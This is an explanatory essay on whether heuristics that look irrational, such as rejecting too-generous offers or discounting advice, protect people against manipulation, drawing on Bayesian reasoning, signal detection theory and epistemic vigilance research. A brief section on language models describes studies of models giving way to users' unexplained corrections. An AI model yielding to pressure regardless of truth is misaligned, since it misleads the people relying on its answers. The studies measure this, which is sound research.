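# Do human heuristics that look irrational protect people against manipulation?

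## What makes a heuristic look irrational, and why an opponent changes the test

A heuristic is a simple rule for judging or choosing that uses only part of the available information, such as buying the brand one recognises or walking away from anything that sounds too good to be true. Psychologists have spent some fifty years documenting the errors such rules cause, and many regard those errors as defects in human reasoning. But a rule that loses money in the laboratory, where usually nobody wants to cheat the participant, might save money in ordinary life, where quite a few people do. The question is whether heuristics that look irrational protect people against manipulation, which means influencing someone's beliefs or choices for one's own ends in ways that do not depend on what is true or good for them. The same question arises for language models, which now read strangers' documents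 and act on what they find there.

A small experiment in *People Reject Free Money and Cheap Deals Because They Infer Phantom Costs* (Vonasch, Mofradidoost and Gray, 2024) illustrates the behaviour in dispute. A student offered chocolate-chip cookies to 200 strangers sitting alone on a university campus, saying they were left over from a meal with friends. He offered some people a free cookie and others two dollars to eat one. The analysis excluded 18 people who had misunderstood him, could not eat cookies or guessed that they were in a study. Among the rest, 39.4% of those offered a free cookie ate it, compared with 20.5% of those offered money as well. Many said afterwards that they had thought something was wrong with the cookies. The cookies were ordinary, so people who refused the paid offer gave up a snack and two dollars without avoiding any harm.

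### Two standards

This contradicts standard economic models, in which anyone who would accept an offer at one price should be at least as willing to accept it at a better price. That requirement rests on two more general standards, one for beliefs and one for choices.

The standard for beliefs is Bayes' rule, which sets how far a piece of evidence should move an opinion, based on how much more often the evidence turns up when the opinion is true than when it is false. Suppose, using invented figures for the cookie example, that one such stranger in a thousand means harm, that half of the harmful ones add money to the offer, and that one in a hundred of the harmless ones does. Among 100,000 strangers, 100 are harmful, 50 of whom offer money, and 99,900 are harmless, 999 of whom offer money. So 50 of the 1,049 offers with money are traps, or about 4.8%, compared with about 0.05% of the offers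 without money. On these assumptions, someone who grows more suspicious on hearing about the two dollars is reasoning correctly.

The standard for choices is expected utility: weigh the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up, and take the option with the highest total. Let G be the gain from accepting an honest offer, L the loss from accepting a trap, and p the chance that the offer is a trap. Refusing brings nothing either way. Accepting brings, on average,

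(1 − p) × G − p × L

and this is above zero only when

p < G / (G + L).

With G = 10 and L = 500, the threshold is 10/510, or about 2%. The unpaid cookie, at 0.05%, is well below it. The paid cookie, at 4.8%, is above it, even though it looks like the better offer. The money raises G a little, which hardly moves the threshold, but it multiplies p almost a hundredfold.

A person who follows this rule will be wrong most of the time. About 95 of every 100 paid offers are honest, and refusing those gives up 950. Refusing the other five avoids a loss of 2,500. An observer who counts 95 mistakes and five good decisions may well conclude that the person is paranoid.

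Biologists and evolutionary psychologists reached much the same result from other starting points. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, considers an animal that hears a noise which might be a lion. Running uses 100 calories and a lion attack loses the animal 10,000, so running is the better choice whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. When the chance is only just above 1%, 99 flights in 100 are needless, but running is still the best choice. (Nesse's threshold is the loss from running divided by the loss from an attack, without the sum in the denominator, because the animal uses calories to run whether or not there is a lion. Someone who refuses an offer loses something only if the offer was honest. When L is large, the two formulas nearly agree.) Haselton and Buss (2000), in *Error Management Theory*, use fire alarms to make the general point that when one kind of mistake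 does far more harm than the other, a bias toward the less harmful kind can increase the number of mistakes while reducing their total harm.

Refusing does not require a false belief. A person who puts the chance of a trap at exactly 4.8% can refuse and satisfy both standards. A person who refuses because they are convinced that the stranger is a poisoner also makes the right choice, but their belief violates Bayes' rule. McKay and Efferson argue that the novel claim in error management theory concerns the second person. The claim is that biased beliefs can be useful because they make people behave cautiously, and it also needs the assumption that something limits people's capacity to form accurate beliefs. We cannot distinguish these two people using experiments that record only what people do, such as the one with the cookies.

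The acceptance rule is also a weak defence of human caution, because a large enough L makes every refusal rational. The defence works only if someone can estimate how common traps are and how much people lose to them. If one offer in 10,000 is a trap, then with the same G and L, a habit of refusing gives up more than it saves. Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier (2011) argue similarly in *Heuristic decision making* that the assumptions behind rational models often fail in real decisions, so how well any heuristic works has to be settled by evidence.

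### When the other side has aims

So far p has been a fixed number, like the chance of rain. That is reasonable when there is no opponent with plans of their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates the difference by comparing kicking a rock down a hill with kicking a person down it. For the rock, one needs to know its weight and the slope, but a person may dodge, hit back, or guess what is coming.

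The same article gives a longer example with three bridges over a river. The first is safe, falling rocks make the second deadly 10% of the time, and cobras make the third deadly 20% of the time. A traveller with no enemies should take the safe bridge, and choosing the cobras would be foolish. The example then adds a pursuer with a gun on the far bank, who will shoot the traveller if she is waiting at the bridge he crosses. She will wait at the safe bridge because it is the obvious choice. But if the traveller reasons his way to a different bridge, the pursuer can follow the same reasoning and wait there instead.

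The traveller can escape the circle by choosing a bridge at random, with odds of about 30% for the safe bridge, 33% for the rocks and 37% for the cobras. This gives the traveller about a 60% chance of survival wherever the pursuer stands. The best policy therefore uses the most dangerous bridge most often. Someone who saw the traveller walk toward the cobras, but did not know about the gun, would judge the choice irrational.

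An opponent also changes how far evidence should move someone's beliefs. If a barometer falls before nine in ten wet days and one in ten dry days, someone who thought rain and sun equally likely should put the chance of rain at 90% after seeing it fall. But if a car salesman praises 95% of his good cars and 90% of his bad ones, his praise should raise a buyer's estimate of the chance that a car is good from 50% to only about 51%. A buyer who finds no fault in an excellent sales talk and stays unmoved looks stubborn, but may only be allowing for the fact that the talk would have been excellent even if the car were bad.

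The number of traps also depends on how people respond to them. A swindler who spends 1 on each offer and takes 20 from each person who accepts makes a profit only if more than one person in twenty accepts. If enough people refuse, swindlers will stop making the offer. Part of the benefit of a suspicious habit may therefore go to people who never meet a swindler, and experiments on single refusals won't measure it. But opponents can also adapt to the habit. If people are known to refuse cookies that come with money, a poisoner will leave out the money. This ability to plan around a predictable rule is the main reason to doubt that any fixed heuristic protects for long against someone who has studied it.

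People seem to take some account of whether they are dealing with a mind. When an offer seems too generous, they infer hidden drawbacks, called phantom costs. *The Role of Agent's Anthropomorphism in Shaping Phantom Costs*, by Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch, reports that in earlier experiments with a small robot called Nao, people also inferred phantom costs from the robot's offers, though smaller ones than from a human's.

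### Warier or more discerning

If refusing is sometimes right, we can't learn much about whether a habit protects anyone by counting refusals. A person might refuse the bad offers and take the good ones, or might refuse nearly everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise, distinguishes these two cases.

The theory supposes that every message leaves the listener with some impression of how trustworthy it is. Good messages make a better impression on average, but the two sets overlap, because some lies sound fine and some truths sound odd. The listener sets a bar and accepts whatever clears it. Here a hit is a good message that the listener accepts, and a false alarm is a harmful message that the listener accepts. The theory then defines two quantities:

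d' = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ × [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is about −1.64. The first quantity, d', measures how far apart the two sets of impressions lie. It measures discernment, or how much more readily someone accepts true or helpful messages than false or harmful ones. The criterion, c, shows where the listener has set the threshold for accepting a message. It measures readiness to yield, or how easily someone accepts messages overall, whether good or bad. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) sets out the convention that a negative c means a lean toward "yes" and a positive c a lean toward "no". Some authors drop the minus sign from the formula, which reverses the meaning.

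Consider three listeners.

| Listener | Good messages accepted | Harmful messages accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Wary | 50% | 5% | 1.64 | 0.82 |
| Discerning | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 0.40 |

The figures for the even-handed listener match a worked example in Georgeson's *Sensitivity and Bias* about doctors looking for tumours on X-rays. The wary listener is no better at telling good messages from harmful ones, but sets a higher bar for accepting any message. As a result, the wary listener falls for a quarter as many harmful messages as the even-handed one, but accepts only half of all good messages. The discerning listener is better at telling the two apart, rejecting the same share of harmful messages as the wary listener while accepting as many good ones as the even-handed listener.

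Simpler scores mix up the two quantities. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes two people who get 84% and 74% of the answers right in a memory test. Their memories are equally good, with a d' of 2.0 each, but the second person is more willing to say that a face looks familiar. A remedy for one problem may do nothing for the other. Stanislaw and Todorov mention research on juries in which the wording of the instructions on reasonable doubt changed how willing jurors were to convict, but did not make them better at telling the guilty from the innocent. A warning about scams could easily make people more suspicious without making them better at telling scams from honest offers.

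d' is independent of the bar only if both sets of impressions follow a bell curve with the same spread, and Stanislaw and Todorov consider the equal spread particularly doubtful. So a difference as small as the one between 1.68 and 1.64 should count as no difference. When there is an opponent, d' also depends on the opponent as well as the listener, because a competent manipulator works to make harmful messages look like good ones, which pushes the two sets together and lowers d'.

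Pfänder and Altay's *Spotting false news and doubting true news* pooled 67 articles in which 194,438 participants from 40 countries judged the accuracy of true and false news. People distinguished true from false news well, with an average gap of 1.12 standard deviations between their ratings. They also leaned toward doubt, and were somewhat better at rating false news as false than true news as true (a difference of 0.32). These figures compare average ratings, but where the raw answers were available, the same findings held for d', which measures discernment, and c, which measures bias.

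A habit counts as protection, then, if it leads people to accept fewer harmful messages without refusing too many good ones. How many is too many depends on the stakes. Compared with the even-handed listener, the wary one accepts 15 fewer of every 100 harmful messages, but also 30 fewer of every 100 good ones. With G = 10 and L = 500, wariness is the better policy once about 4% of all messages are harmful. If a harmful message does only as much harm as a good one does good, wariness is better only when more than two thirds are harmful. The same caution can be sensible toward emails that ask for a bank password and wasteful toward a doctor's advice.

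### Language models

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next in a passage. With only this training, it continues a text in whatever direction the text was already going. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, in which they train it on examples of good answers, then reward it for answers that people prefer and, in newer models, for solving tasks that a computer can check. Post-training can therefore change how easily a model gives way to its user, and rewarding it for pleasing people does not necessarily teach it to recognize when they are wrong.

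The two measures are fairly easy to apply to models. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses the same formulas to study when a model should act, where a hit means acting when it should and a false alarm means acting when it should not. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) studies epistemic vigilance in models, meaning the capacities a listener uses to judge whether to believe a source and its message. In its first study, a user tells the model that its answer is not right and asks it to change to another one. The wording is the same whether the new answer is correct or incorrect, and it contains no reasons, facts or figures. A model that always gives in and a model that never does would both score zero for discernment, because each responds the same way to correct and incorrect suggestions.

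## The view that people are built to resist being misled

One school of thought in psychology holds that evolution has given people several ways to tell good messages from harmful ones. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that humans have a set of mental mechanisms for dealing with the risk that others will misinform them, by accident or on purpose. Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist and one of the paper's seven authors, later made the case to a wider public in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He argues that nearly all attempts at mass persuasion fail, whether they come from preachers, politicians or advertisers, and that the common view of the public as gullible is wrong.

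People can be vigilant in this sense and still trust others a great deal. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking down a crowded street. People do this without fear, though anyone might bump into them, because they pay some attention to where others are going, and more when someone looks absent-minded or aggressive. Sperber and colleagues think conversation works the same way. They use the comparison to argue against philosophers and psychologists who hold that people believe what they hear unless circumstances give them a reason for doubt. They reply that a listener must already be watching for such circumstances to recognise them.

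### The evolutionary argument

The argument begins with a difference between what speakers and listeners want. A listener wants information that is true and relevant. A speaker wants to have some effect on the listener, and a falsehood will sometimes achieve it better than the truth. Parents teaching their own children have little to gain from misleading them, but people also talk to rivals, sellers and strangers. The steps are roughly these:

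1. Premise: speaking and listening both take effort, and natural selection tends to remove costly behaviour that brings no benefit on average.
2. Premise: the interests of speakers and listeners overlap but rarely coincide, so speakers sometimes gain by misleading.
3. Premise: humans depend on communication for almost everything they do, and probably have for most of their recent evolution.
4. Inference: on average, both speakers and listeners have gained from communication.
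5. Inference: listeners must have been able to reject enough of the harmful messages to keep it worthwhile.
6. Inference: this ability evolved alongside the ability to communicate.

Mercier credits the core of the argument to the biologist Richard Dawkins and a colleague. In a 2024 interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Mercier compares a listener who gets only noise or harm from others to an animal living in a cave. Such an animal's descendants may lose their sight because it is no use to them, and the listener's descendants would likewise stop listening.

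It is fairly safe to say that both sides have gained on average, but less certain that the listeners' filtering explains the gain. By the acceptance rule, someone who believes everything still benefits overall if few enough messages are harmful. If a harmful message does nine times as much harm as a good one does good, fewer than one in ten messages can be harmful. Speakers might be honest for other reasons, such as affection or the trouble of keeping a lie consistent, in which case credulous listeners could have done well too. The philosopher Kourken Michaelian has raised an objection of this kind.

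Sperber and colleagues answer that speakers are honest partly because listeners check. If nobody checked, lying would benefit speakers more often, and more of them would lie. The same reasoning applies to the swindler who gives up when too few people accept. But listeners need to check only enough to make lying generally not worth the risk, so we can infer little from this argument about how well they detect any particular trick. Sperber and colleagues describe several of their own assumptions as "rather speculative".

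Mercier also argues that humans became more open to messages over time, contrary to the common account in which gullible ancestors grew more suspicious as liars grew more skilful. In the interview, he points out that chimpanzees generally ignore a person who points to show them where something is. If the common ancestor of chimpanzees and humans was more like a chimpanzee in this respect, then humans started out closed to most messages and came to accept far more of them. Checking made this possible, because a listener who can reject bad messages can be more open to good ones. Mercier calls the result "open vigilance", which he says is a new name for epistemic vigilance.

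Two of his examples from biology show why reliable communication depends more on whether a signal can be checked than on shared interests. Some gazelles jump on the spot when wild dogs approach, which a sick or injured gazelle cannot do. The dogs can therefore rely on the signal to avoid a useless chase, even though they want to eat the gazelle. A mother and her foetus share far more interests, but the foetus has no reliable way to show how much food it needs. It produces large amounts of hormones to increase its supply, the mother produces large amounts to reduce it, and she ends up giving about what she would have given anyway.

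On this view, people accept a message only after it has passed some check, so they should be harder to persuade when they are too tired or distracted to think. If they instead believed first and checked later, they should believe more of what they hear in that state. Mercier says that research supports the first prediction, and cites the Korean War, when captors starved, beat and lectured prisoners to turn them into communists but made almost no sincere converts. The example is weaker evidence than it seems, because the prisoners had good reason to distrust their captors and might have resisted for that reason no matter how tired they were.

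### Who is speaking

A reliable informant has to know the truth and be willing to share it. Sperber and colleagues call these conditions competence and benevolence, and point out that both depend on the topic and the situation. In their example, Joan is generally trustworthy about Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one.

People judge competence by keeping track of who has had access to what. Someone who saw a mutual friend yesterday probably knows more about her than someone who last saw her in the spring. A friend who has repaired one computer is also a sensible person to ask about the next. According to Mercier, people judge benevolence on two time scales. In the short run, the listener can consider what the speaker gains from this particular message. Even a loving brother's advice to fold should not be believed when he is an opponent in the poker game. In the long run, relatives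 and close friends have a stake in each other's welfare and would lose the relationship if they betrayed each other.

People are much worse at reading honesty from a speaker's manner. Sperber and colleagues review research in which observers had great difficulty spotting lies from behaviour, even when the observers were trained or the liars were three years old. People do judge a stranger's trustworthiness very quickly. In an experiment by Willis and Todorov, ratings from participants who saw a face for a tenth of a second correlated at 0.73 with ratings from people who could look for as long as they liked. But quick, consistent impressions can still be wrong. The case for vigilance toward the source therefore has to rest on what listeners know about a speaker's knowledge and motives, and a competent swindler tries to misrepresent both.

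Research on children suggests that these judgements begin early. By the age of two, children often try to correct statements they think are false. In experiments modelled on Solomon Asch's studies of conformity, several people in turn gave the same plainly wrong answer in front of a child, and most three-year-olds still relied on what they had seen themselves. Three-year-olds also prefer informants who have been right before. Mascaro and Sperber found that they also prefer kind informants and consider what others have told them about an informant's character.

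Children seem to begin understanding deception at about four, when they can predict that a dishonest informant will say something false even though the informant claims to be helpful. They don't need this understanding to choose the kinder of two people. At about the same age, they start to pass standard tests of whether they understand that others can hold mistaken beliefs, and they become more willing and able to mislead people. In *Epistemic trust*, Shafto, Eaves and colleagues present a computational model of how children might reason about an informant's knowledge and intentions while learning about the world from that informant. The early start fits an evolved capacity, but children could also have learned about deception from several years with siblings who tease and adults who make things up.

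### Whether the message fits

Listeners can also judge a message by its content. Suppose you believe that Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you that he is 22. Becoming a doctor takes many years, so either Lucy is wrong or Gil is not a doctor. Sperber and colleagues argue that this check takes very little effort, because understanding what Lucy said already brings to mind what you know about Gil, and you notice the clash without searching your memory for objections.

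When someone tells you something that conflicts with what you believe, your response depends on how much you trust them and how sure you are of your belief. If a drunk in the street says there is a white elephant around the corner, you ignore him. If you had guessed that Gil was in his early twenties and he tells you he is 29, you correct yourself. If you are confident in both the speaker and your own opinion, you have to become less confident in one of them, and deciding which takes some thought.

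Mercier regards plausibility checking, in which people dismiss a claim because it contradicts what they already think, as the most basic of the defences. It looks much like confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports one's existing beliefs and to interpret other evidence in their favour. In the interview, Mercier argues that the habit makes it hard for other people to plant harmful beliefs. People who reject whatever does not fit their beliefs will keep their existing mistakes, but they will not adopt many new ones from liars.

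Bayes' rule supports part of this defence. Suppose a friend calls to say there is an elephant in your garden. Assume the chance of this on any given day is one in a million, your friend would certainly tell you if it were true, and on one day in 10,000 your friend would tell you so falsely, as a joke or by mistake. After the call, the chance of an elephant is still only about 1%, so you are right to doubt your friend even though they are almost always truthful.

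But the call should have raised your estimate from one in a million to one in a hundred. If a second friend, who has not spoken to the first, calls with the same news, the chance rises to about 99%. Someone who tests each message separately against the original belief, and rejects it when it fails, will dismiss both calls and still not expect an elephant. So a filter and a bias can produce the same response to one message, and their responses differ only when evidence accumulates. Mercier accepts that people may hold on to a false belief, but argues that they rarely move in the wrong direction. He knows of two documented cases in which correct information made people surer of a false belief, compared with dozens or perhaps hundreds of experiments in which they moved toward the evidence, though often by too little.

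More seriously, the check offers little protection against falsehoods that already seem right. Mercier's own example is bloodletting. About a third of the world's cultures have practiced it, and many of them had never heard of the Greek and Roman physicians whose authority is usually blamed for keeping it alive in Europe for centuries. The idea that something bad has to come out of a sick body seems to occur to people without any persuasion. Mercier takes this as evidence against gullibility, but it also suggests that a manipulator selling harmful cures would do best with one that matches what patients already believe about illness.

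### Weighing arguments

If listeners accepted only what fitted their beliefs, they would learn little from others. Trust in the source can lead them to accept a claim that conflicts with their beliefs, as when a friend who knows about computers says you have chosen the wrong one. Argument can do the same, even when the listener has no particular trust in the speaker.

Sperber and colleagues give an example of a speaker using a listener's habit of checking for consistency to persuade him. Andy says that Steve doesn't seem to have a girlfriend these days. Barbara thinks he does, but expects that Andy would not take her word for it, so she remarks that Steve has been visiting New York a lot lately. Andy can easily accept this, and may have noticed it himself. Once he thinks about the visits, a girlfriend seems much more likely, and he reaches a conclusion he would have rejected if Barbara had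 simply stated it.

Mercier and Sperber believe that people reason mainly to produce arguments that convince others, and to examine other people's arguments so that they are convinced only when they should be. This would explain a different form of confirmation bias, in which people who are asked to think about a question come up mostly with reasons for their own side. Such a bias would be strange if reasoning were meant for finding the truth on one's own, but it is what we would expect if reasoning is meant for persuasion. It can even save effort when two people disagree and both want the right answer, because each can collect reasons for just one side and criticise the other's.

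The arrangement fails when everyone in a group agrees, because nobody looks for the weak points. Sperber and colleagues say that discussion in such groups commonly makes people more extreme. The arrangement should also fail when one party, such as a manipulator, has no interest in the right answer.

Mercier cites experiments with short logical and mathematical puzzles as evidence that people yield to good arguments. Most people get these puzzles wrong at first and feel sure of their answer, yet readily change it when someone shows them the solution. He also mentions the mathematicians who had spent years trying to give mathematics a complete logical foundation and who, in his telling, gave up as soon as they read Kurt Gödel's proof that it could not be done. In both cases, the listener can verify every step. Arguments about a pension plan or a vaccine usually contain facts that the listener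 has to take from someone else, so the listener must still decide whom to trust.

### Reasoning back from a motive

The theory so far says which things a vigilant listener considers, without saying how much each should count. Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2025), in *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice*, supply a formal model for motives. They assume that a speaker choosing what to say weighs the listener's reward against their own:

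joint reward = λ × (listener's reward) + (1 − λ) × (speaker's reward)

The number λ measures the speaker's benevolence, from 0 if they care only about themselves to 1 if they care only about the listener. The speaker imagines a naive listener who acts on advice without asking why the speaker gave it, and tends to choose the advice that would bring the highest joint reward. The number β sets how consistently the speaker does this. The vigilant listener considers how likely this speaker would have been to give this advice if the option were good and if it were bad, then applies Bayes' rule.

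Suppose a buyer thinks a product is as likely to be good as bad. Two advisers each recommend 90% of good products, but the disinterested one also recommends 10% of bad products, and the paid one 80%. If the disinterested adviser recommends the product, the buyer should put the chance that it is good at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1), or 90%. If the paid adviser recommends it, the chance is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%, so the paid adviser's recommendation, like the car salesman's praise, is almost no evidence that the product is good.

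The model could explain such percentages. Suppose a good product is worth 1 to the buyer and a bad one −1, and the adviser earns a commission, also worth 1, on any sale. The naive buyer buys whatever the adviser recommends and nothing else. With β = 2.2, the chance of a recommendation is 1 / (1 + e^(−2.2 × joint reward)). For a good product the joint reward is 1 whatever the value of λ, so every adviser recommends it 90% of the time. For a bad one it is 1 − 2λ, so the more the adviser cares about the buyer, the less likely a recommendation is.

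| Adviser's benevolence (λ) | Chance of recommending a bad product | Buyer's belief that a recommended product is good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% |
| 0.8 | 21% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 64% |
| 0.18 | 80% | 53% |
| 0 | 90% | 50% |

A listener should therefore discount a stranger's advice heavily when the stranger earns a commission, but a close friend's only slightly. If the adviser gains and loses exactly what the buyer does, the joint reward no longer depends on λ, and even a perfectly selfish adviser is as informative as the kindest one in the table. A listener who ignored everyone who is paid would wrongly dismiss this adviser.

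Oktar and colleagues tested whether people make these distinctions. In their first experiment, 626 adults in the United States read about someone recommending a credit card, a house or a medical prescription. In the credit card version, the adviser was a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, who would receive nothing, $10, $100 or $1,000 if the participant signed up. Participants rated how good the card was for each of the 16 combinations. Larger bonuses made them more doubtful and closer relationships made them less so. A bonus also raised their doubts less when the adviser seemed to care about them. The average ratings correlated with the model's predictions at 0.96 for credit cards, 0.94 for houses and 0.99 for prescriptions. In a second experiment, with 555 participants, the adviser and listener shared the pay-offs. Incentives then increased trust, which the model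 predicts but simple heuristics do not.

Those correlations do not show that each person reasons this way, because they are between averages and the researchers fitted three of the model's parameters to the participants' answers. The task also required little vigilance, since the text stated the size of the bonus and the researchers excluded 44 people who failed to recognise that a clearly better reward was better for the adviser. People seem to allow sensibly for a motive they know about, but most manipulators take care to hide theirs, and the experiment does not measure how often people would notice. Watson and Morgan come closer to real conflict in *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?*, which uses a two-player online task where a competitive incentive favoured dishonest advice and also reduced its influence.

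A manipulator can also mislead without saying anything false. *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance* (Fang, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a researcher, funded by a drug company, who truthfully reports that some patients improved but leaves out that most did not. The paper simulates two kinds of listener. The credulous listener assumes that speakers are trying to inform, so it learns quickly when they are but is easily misled when they are not. The vigilant listener allows for a possible agenda. It needs more messages to learn, but it gets closer to the truth even when the speaker only wants to persuade.

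The vigilant listener avoids being misled by considering what the speaker could have said instead. If nine patients in ten had improved, someone promoting the drug would have said "nearly all". A listener who hears only "some" can infer that the promoter could not truthfully make the stronger claim. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) uses similar reasoning to explain why weak evidence in favour of something can make people believe it less. For example, if the best an estate agent can say about a house is that it has a handsome letterbox, the buyer has reason to worry about the rest of the house.

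Fang and colleagues simulated listeners, so their results show that vigilance would help but not whether people have it. There is some evidence that they don't. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) cites *Selective Truths*, a later paper by much the same team as Fang's, as finding that listeners lack this kind of vigilance. In *When a helpful bias is unhelpful*, Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2026) gave people clues to the size and position of a hidden rectangle from informants with different intentions, and report limits in how people reason about deliberately misleading evidence. People may adjust well for a motive they can see but poorly for facts that someone has left out.

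### How people judge the news

The largest body of evidence supporting Mercier is Pfänder and Altay's meta-analysis of news judgements, which found that people told true stories from false ones well and leaned slightly toward doubt. In 298 of the 303 effects they collected, people rated true news as more accurate than false news. The lean toward doubt was less consistent, appearing in 203. Each tendency also appeared in most individuals. Among the 42,074 people whose individual answers were available, 80% rated true stories above false ones on average, and 59% leaned toward doubt.

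People were about equally good at telling true from false whether or not a story suited their political side, but they were much more doubtful of stories that did not, by 0.78 standard deviations. They showed no overall lean toward doubt for stories that did. Plausibility checking would be expected to produce this pattern, because it sets a higher bar for unwelcome news whether it is true or false.

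It is less clear how people told true stories from false ones. People detect lies in conversation at roughly chance level, and Pfänder and Altay suggest that news offers better clues, because false stories tend to be more sensational and to come from outlets that people already distrust. But discernment was not clearly better in studies that displayed each story's source than in studies that did not, which suggests that people relied on the content. If so, the ability depends on false news looking different from true news, and someone could defeat it by writing false stories in the dull style of an ordinary report.

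The studies have two further limits. Researchers asked participants to judge accuracy, which may have made them more attentive than they are when scrolling through a feed. Most of the false stories also came from fact-checking websites. Fact-checkers have limited time and may well choose claims that already look suspicious, which would make the test easier. In three of the papers, researchers avoided this problem by collecting headlines from news outlets automatically and having people rate them soon after publication. Across the 53 effects in these papers, from 10,170 participants, all in the United States, discernment was lower than the overall average and people leaned toward belief. So the lean toward doubt seems to depend on which false stories researchers use, and it is the part of the finding that most directly contradicts the idea of a gullible public.

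### What the defenders concede

Evolution could only have adapted people to the conditions their ancestors lived in, where most claims came from people they knew and could question. Mercier agrees that the modern world is different and that people now make some bad decisions about what to believe. He thinks the main error is rejecting good information. He says in the interview that almost everyone who believes a fair election was stolen has also heard the correct version and rejected it. But such a person has also accepted a falsehood, so excessive doubt is only part of the error.

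Sperber and colleagues are more pessimistic about information that spreads through a whole population. A listener can question a neighbour who passes on a rumour, but cannot see how many people the rumour has passed through. If each of five people in a chain gets things right 90% of the time, the chance that all five did is 59%. Hearing the same rumour from ten friends adds little if they all got it from one source. People also often accept a reputation simply because others do. Sperber and colleagues admit that vigilance does not stop mistaken ideas and undeserved reputations from taking over entire societies. They put more hope in institutions such as courts, professional examinations and scientific review, which organise the checking that individuals cannot do alone.

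Mercier accounts for the many strange things people believe mainly by distinguishing intuitive beliefs from reflective ones. Intuitive beliefs, such as the belief that there is a desk in front of you, guide what people do. People can hold reflective beliefs just as confidently, but these have little effect on their behaviour. An employee who has seen the boss shredding documents keeps quiet out of fear, whereas people who say that the CIA planned the attacks of September 11, 2001 announce it in public and do not seem to expect the agency to come after them. When the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that setting such beliefs aside was a bit of a trick, Mercier granted the point and said that people are less vigilant about beliefs that have few consequences for them.

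This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test. If a false belief has done its holder no visible harm, a defender can always say that vigilance was never triggered. A fair test would have to establish beforehand which beliefs are harmful to hold and then see whether people are more careful about those. Mercier concedes that he has found no good explanation for the popularity of homeopathy in France, though he notes that it is cheap and harmless as long as nobody uses it in place of a treatment they need.

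Mercier argues in the book that many advertisements work without fooling anyone, because competing brands of toothpaste or soda are nearly identical and a shopper loses nothing by picking the one with the appealing advert. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* accepts this but points out that people who respond to minor cues when they lose nothing by it also give others an opportunity to manipulate them. The habit is harmless only while the products are alike, and the seller usually knows better than the shopper when they are not.

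Mercier thinks that people are hard to fool, and that most of their mistakes about whom to trust come from trusting too little. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2018), which he co-wrote, suggests that such caution is adaptive because a sender's interests rarely match the receiver's perfectly. Mercier gives the example of a neighbour who asks to borrow a drill. Refusing keeps the drill safe, but the owner loses the chance of a good neighbour who would lend something in return. That loss is easy to overlook because it lies in the future and the owner may never see it.

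## The view that refusing good offers, advice and arguments is protective

Psychologists, economists and philosophers have defended several habits that textbooks describe as errors, arguing that they protect people when the other side is dishonest. People give others' opinions too little weight, turn down offers for being too generous, avoid bets whose odds they do not know, and refuse to believe arguments they cannot answer. Each habit has a downside when the other side is honest, but its defenders think the protection may justify it.

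### Discounting advice

When two people estimate a number and neither is better informed, the average of their estimates is usually more accurate than either one, because their errors partly cancel out. Psychologists measure how far someone moves toward another person's estimate with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final answer − first answer| / |advice − first answer|

A score of 0 means ignoring the advice, 0.5 means averaging it with one's own opinion, and 1 means adopting it outright. People typically score between 0.2 and 0.3, according to the research that Trouche and colleagues review. They call this tendency to stay close to one's first opinion "conservatism".

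We can work out what the habit costs and what it might save. Let e be the typical error of an honest estimate, and suppose that advisers also slant their numbers by a typical amount s, in a direction the listener cannot predict. If the listener gives the advice a weight of w, the average squared error of the final answer is

(1 − w)² × e² + w² × (e² + s²)

and the weight that makes this smallest is e² / (2e² + s²). If nobody slants, the best weight is 0.5, which brings the typical error down to 0.71e. A weight of 0.23 brings it down only to 0.80e, so it wastes about a third of the benefit. But if advisers slant their numbers by one and a half times the typical honest error, a weight of about 0.23 is the best one. That is a lot of slanting to expect from strangers with nothing to gain, though perhaps not from salesmen.

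Trouche and colleagues studied why people discount advice. In four online experiments, they asked people in the United States to estimate life expectancy in eight countries. They then showed participants each of their answers next to one that supposedly came from another participant, and let them revise their own. On most questions the advice was the correct figure, so participants who ignored it were a good deal less accurate than they could have been.

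On one or two questions, the researchers switched the labels. In the first experiment, someone who had answered 64 would read that they had answered 76 and that another participant had answered 64. If people prefer their own answers because they remember the reasons for them, they should have gone back to 64. On average, they moved only 39% of the way, which in this example would take them from 76 to about 71.

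| Experiment | Participants | Weight of advice, ordinary questions | Weight of advice, switched questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An arbitrary number labelled as the participant's own | 99 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| 2. The participant's answers to two questions exchanged | 100 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 3. Answers exchanged, and each lowered by one | 50 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 4. Answers exchanged, and participants told to hurry | 50 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

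These weights exclude the participants who said afterwards that they had noticed a switch, between 16% and 32% of each group. The later experiments controlled for familiarity, because people tend to find a statement truer when they have seen it before, and in the first experiment they had seen the 64 but not the 76. Exchanging two of the participant's own answers made both numbers familiar, and lowering each by one made both slightly unfamiliar. In both cases, people still favoured the number labelled as their own.

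These results rule out the idea that people discount advice only because they know their own reasons and not the adviser's. People might instead invent reasons for whatever they believe to be their opinion. Trouche and colleagues argue that inventing reasons should take time, yet people told to hurry discounted advice just as much, and people who took longer did not discount it more. The test is not very strong, since the hurried group still took 5.4 seconds per answer, compared with 6.3 seconds without the instruction, and five seconds is long enough to think of a reason.

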